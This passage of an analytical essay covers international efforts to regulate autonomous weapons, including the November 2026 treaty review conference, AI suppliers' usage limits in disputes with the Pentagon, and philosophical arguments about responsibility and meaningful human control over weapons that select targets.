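Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. This may be the hardest problem for supporters of a treaty. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines offers evidence for both sides. Russia and the United States never joined, but most countries did, and they destroyed millions of stored mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly restrain countries that feel safe but lose members that feel threatened.

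### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew before the conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries said in September 2025 that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 backed the work on this basis a year later. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier two, because being open to a treaty is a weaker commitment than endorsing a text.

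The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. Jurist reports that on 21 November opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the Group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only once it is drafted.

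Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both are fair. The Group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to produce one, but a government that opposes binding rules can take part in the drafting for two years and still block them at the end. Drafting is also harder when the text's legal force is undecided, because a government may accept "must" in a framework that binds nobody but insist on "should" if the same sentence could become law.

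### Limits set by suppliers

A company can set its own limits by refusing to supply a model or component for certain uses. In 2026 the Pentagon challenged limits set by the AI company Anthropic, which would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February.

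In a statement the day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence and offered to help with research to make them reliable. His objection was therefore more about the false-match rate than the morality of letting a machine kill.

When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law. The interim rulings left the company shut out of Pentagon contracts but allowed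 other agencies to use its models, and neither decided how much human control a weapon needs.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline and published part of the contract. The contract bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it cites the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. But the directive does not specify how much human judgement is required, and the Pentagon can change it. The contract may therefore add little to the limits the Pentagon already sets for itself. Anthropic's limit was stricter, and the Pentagon responded by looking for another supplier.

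The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how its forces fight. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a system during an operation. But the developer often knows best where its model fails, and no supplier has to sell a product for a task the product cannot perform safely. A supplier's limit seems most defensible when it states the conditions in which the product has passed its tests, such as viewing angles, weather and types of target, because it then informs the user as well as restricting use.

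A contract cannot bind a buyer who obtains the product indirectly, as the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone presumably obtained their Nvidia computer.

### The responsibility gap

In March 2026, the Chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, described a dispute over whether existing law leaves accountability gaps that new rules should fill, according to ThePrint. The law places its duties on states and individuals, so a machine cannot break it. If a machine selects the wrong target, either a person is held responsible or nobody is.

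The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons three years later in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow assumes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and the more a machine learns from experience, the less its behaviour reflects what they wrote. The commander ordered the weapon's use, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander for a choice of target that did not follow from that order. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to control but is too immature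 to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using the weapon would be unethical.

The military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied to critics of autonomous weapons in 2013 that a human can still be responsible for an engagement in which no human takes part. People decide how to program the weapon and when to use it. A commander who launches a weapon knowing it cannot distinguish civilians in that place commits the wrong at launch, even if the weapon selects the victim an hour later.

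Schmitt's reply works well for reckless launches. In the invented truck example, the user could not know which civilian truck the drone would hit, but could expect before launch that it would hit one per mission. Sparrow's commander seems blameless because nobody can predict the individual choice, but a commander who knows the error rate can predict the result over many missions and can be responsible for accepting it.

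The reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. A user might check the area, set tight limits and choose a well-tested weapon, and the strike might still kill the passengers of a bus that arrives unexpectedly. Under Additional Protocol I, the most serious violations require a wilful act, which the ICRC's commentary takes to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. The International Criminal Court requires that someone intentionally directed the attack at civilians. The user would probably not be guilty of any crime. The usual rule on command responsibility would not help either, because it concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

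Other weapons leave the same gap in responsibility. If a shell with a hidden defect hits a house, perhaps no one is guilty either. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against a weapon whose behaviour people cannot estimate even statistically, and much weaker against a radar-hunting weapon with a known record. The danger is that armies will describe foreseeable errors as hidden defects.

Responsibility can also fall on different people depending on which safeguard failed.

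| What went wrong | Who may have to answer | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The area or target profile was too broad | The commander who approved the settings | The mission file and what the commander knew about civilians |
| The recognition software failed in conditions nobody had tested | The developers and the officials who accepted the weapon | Test reports and the warnings given to users |
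| The timer or self-destruct mechanism failed | The manufacturer, or the unit that maintained it | Wreckage and maintenance records |
| The operator did not stop the attack | The operator, or whoever assigned too many drones to one person | Video, message times and workload |
| Someone loosened a limit | The person who ordered the change | A signed record of the old and new values |
| The scene changed after a careful launch | Perhaps no individual | Proof that a feasible check would not have caught the change |

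The operator is the easiest person to blame because they acted last. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who needed eleven seconds to stop an attack but had only eight had no real control over it.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A victim's family need not prove that a particular soldier committed a crime, but they do have to establish a violation, and an attack can kill civilians without violating the law. A state could agree in advance to compensate anyone its autonomous weapons hit by mistake.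 That would help the families and give the state a financial reason to count its errors, but it would not satisfy Sparrow's demand that there be a person to blame.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what connection between people and a machine would make those people responsible for its actions, and proposed two conditions.

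*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a good reason to hold fire appears, the system's behaviour should change. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

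A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. The drone that struck the bus fails the tracking condition because the passengers were a decisive reason to hold fire and the drone couldn't respond to them. It may still meet the tracing condition if a trained officer set its limits and accepted responsibility. The Patriot battery of 2003 had people at the controls, but neither its alarm nor its crew responded to the fact that the aircraft was friendly. On this account, having a person fire the weapon doesn't guarantee human control. A gun that automatically stops firing when an airliner comes into range may be under better human control than one whose crew approves every shot out of habit.

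This explains more than the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do, but is difficult to turn into a test. No weapon responds to every moral reason, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how many it may miss. Testers could measure tracking by listing facts that should stop an attack, such as a bus beside the radar or a raised white flag, and recording how often the whole system stops when they introduce them, though this would cover only the facts someone had thought to list.

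Tracing is easier to fake. An officer can sign a form accepting responsibility for software that nobody has explained. The signature identifies someone to blame, but it doesn't show that the officer understands the software, which tracing requires. A better check would be to ask that officer, before launch, which civilian objects could trigger the weapon and roughly how often.

### A strike that no one could observe

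Both conditions are hardest to apply when a drone without a radio link attacks behind enemy lines and destroys itself. Nobody on the attacking side can see the strike or stop it. The commander can describe the launch but may never learn what the drone hit.

Such strikes also distort an army's view of its own record. In the earlier example of 1,000 planned attacks, the link worked 60 per cent of the time and the weapon carried on when it failed. Of the 29 wrong strikes, 20 happened in the 400 attacks that nobody watched. If analysts later reviewed the video of the other attacks and found all 9 wrong strikes there, they would calculate an error rate of 9 in 579 completed strikes, or 1.6 per cent. The true rate for all completed strikes was 29 in 979, or 3 per cent. A commander who relied on the video would believe that the weapon's error rate was about half its true value.

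Schmitt's answer still applies here, because an investigator can judge the decision to launch. The mission file can show the settings, the age of the images, the test results and whether a weapon with a link was available. Choosing a weapon that nobody can observe should count as part of that decision. If the commander could have used an observable weapon at little extra risk, the lack of video should not count in the commander's favour.

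Some of the gaps in the evidence are also avoidable. A drone could send one last image in a short burst before impact, or a second drone could photograph the site afterwards. Where jamming prevents both, an army could survey a sample of the sites once it is safe and use the results to correct its estimated error rate.

These records help only if someone other than the attacker can examine them. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine had the wreckage because the drone crashed in a city Ukraine controlled. Any record of who chose the petrol station, and what that person knew about the people living beside it, would be in Russia. The traceability wording that the Geneva group dropped would have required states to be able to reconstruct such a strike, but would not by itself have required them to show anyone the result.
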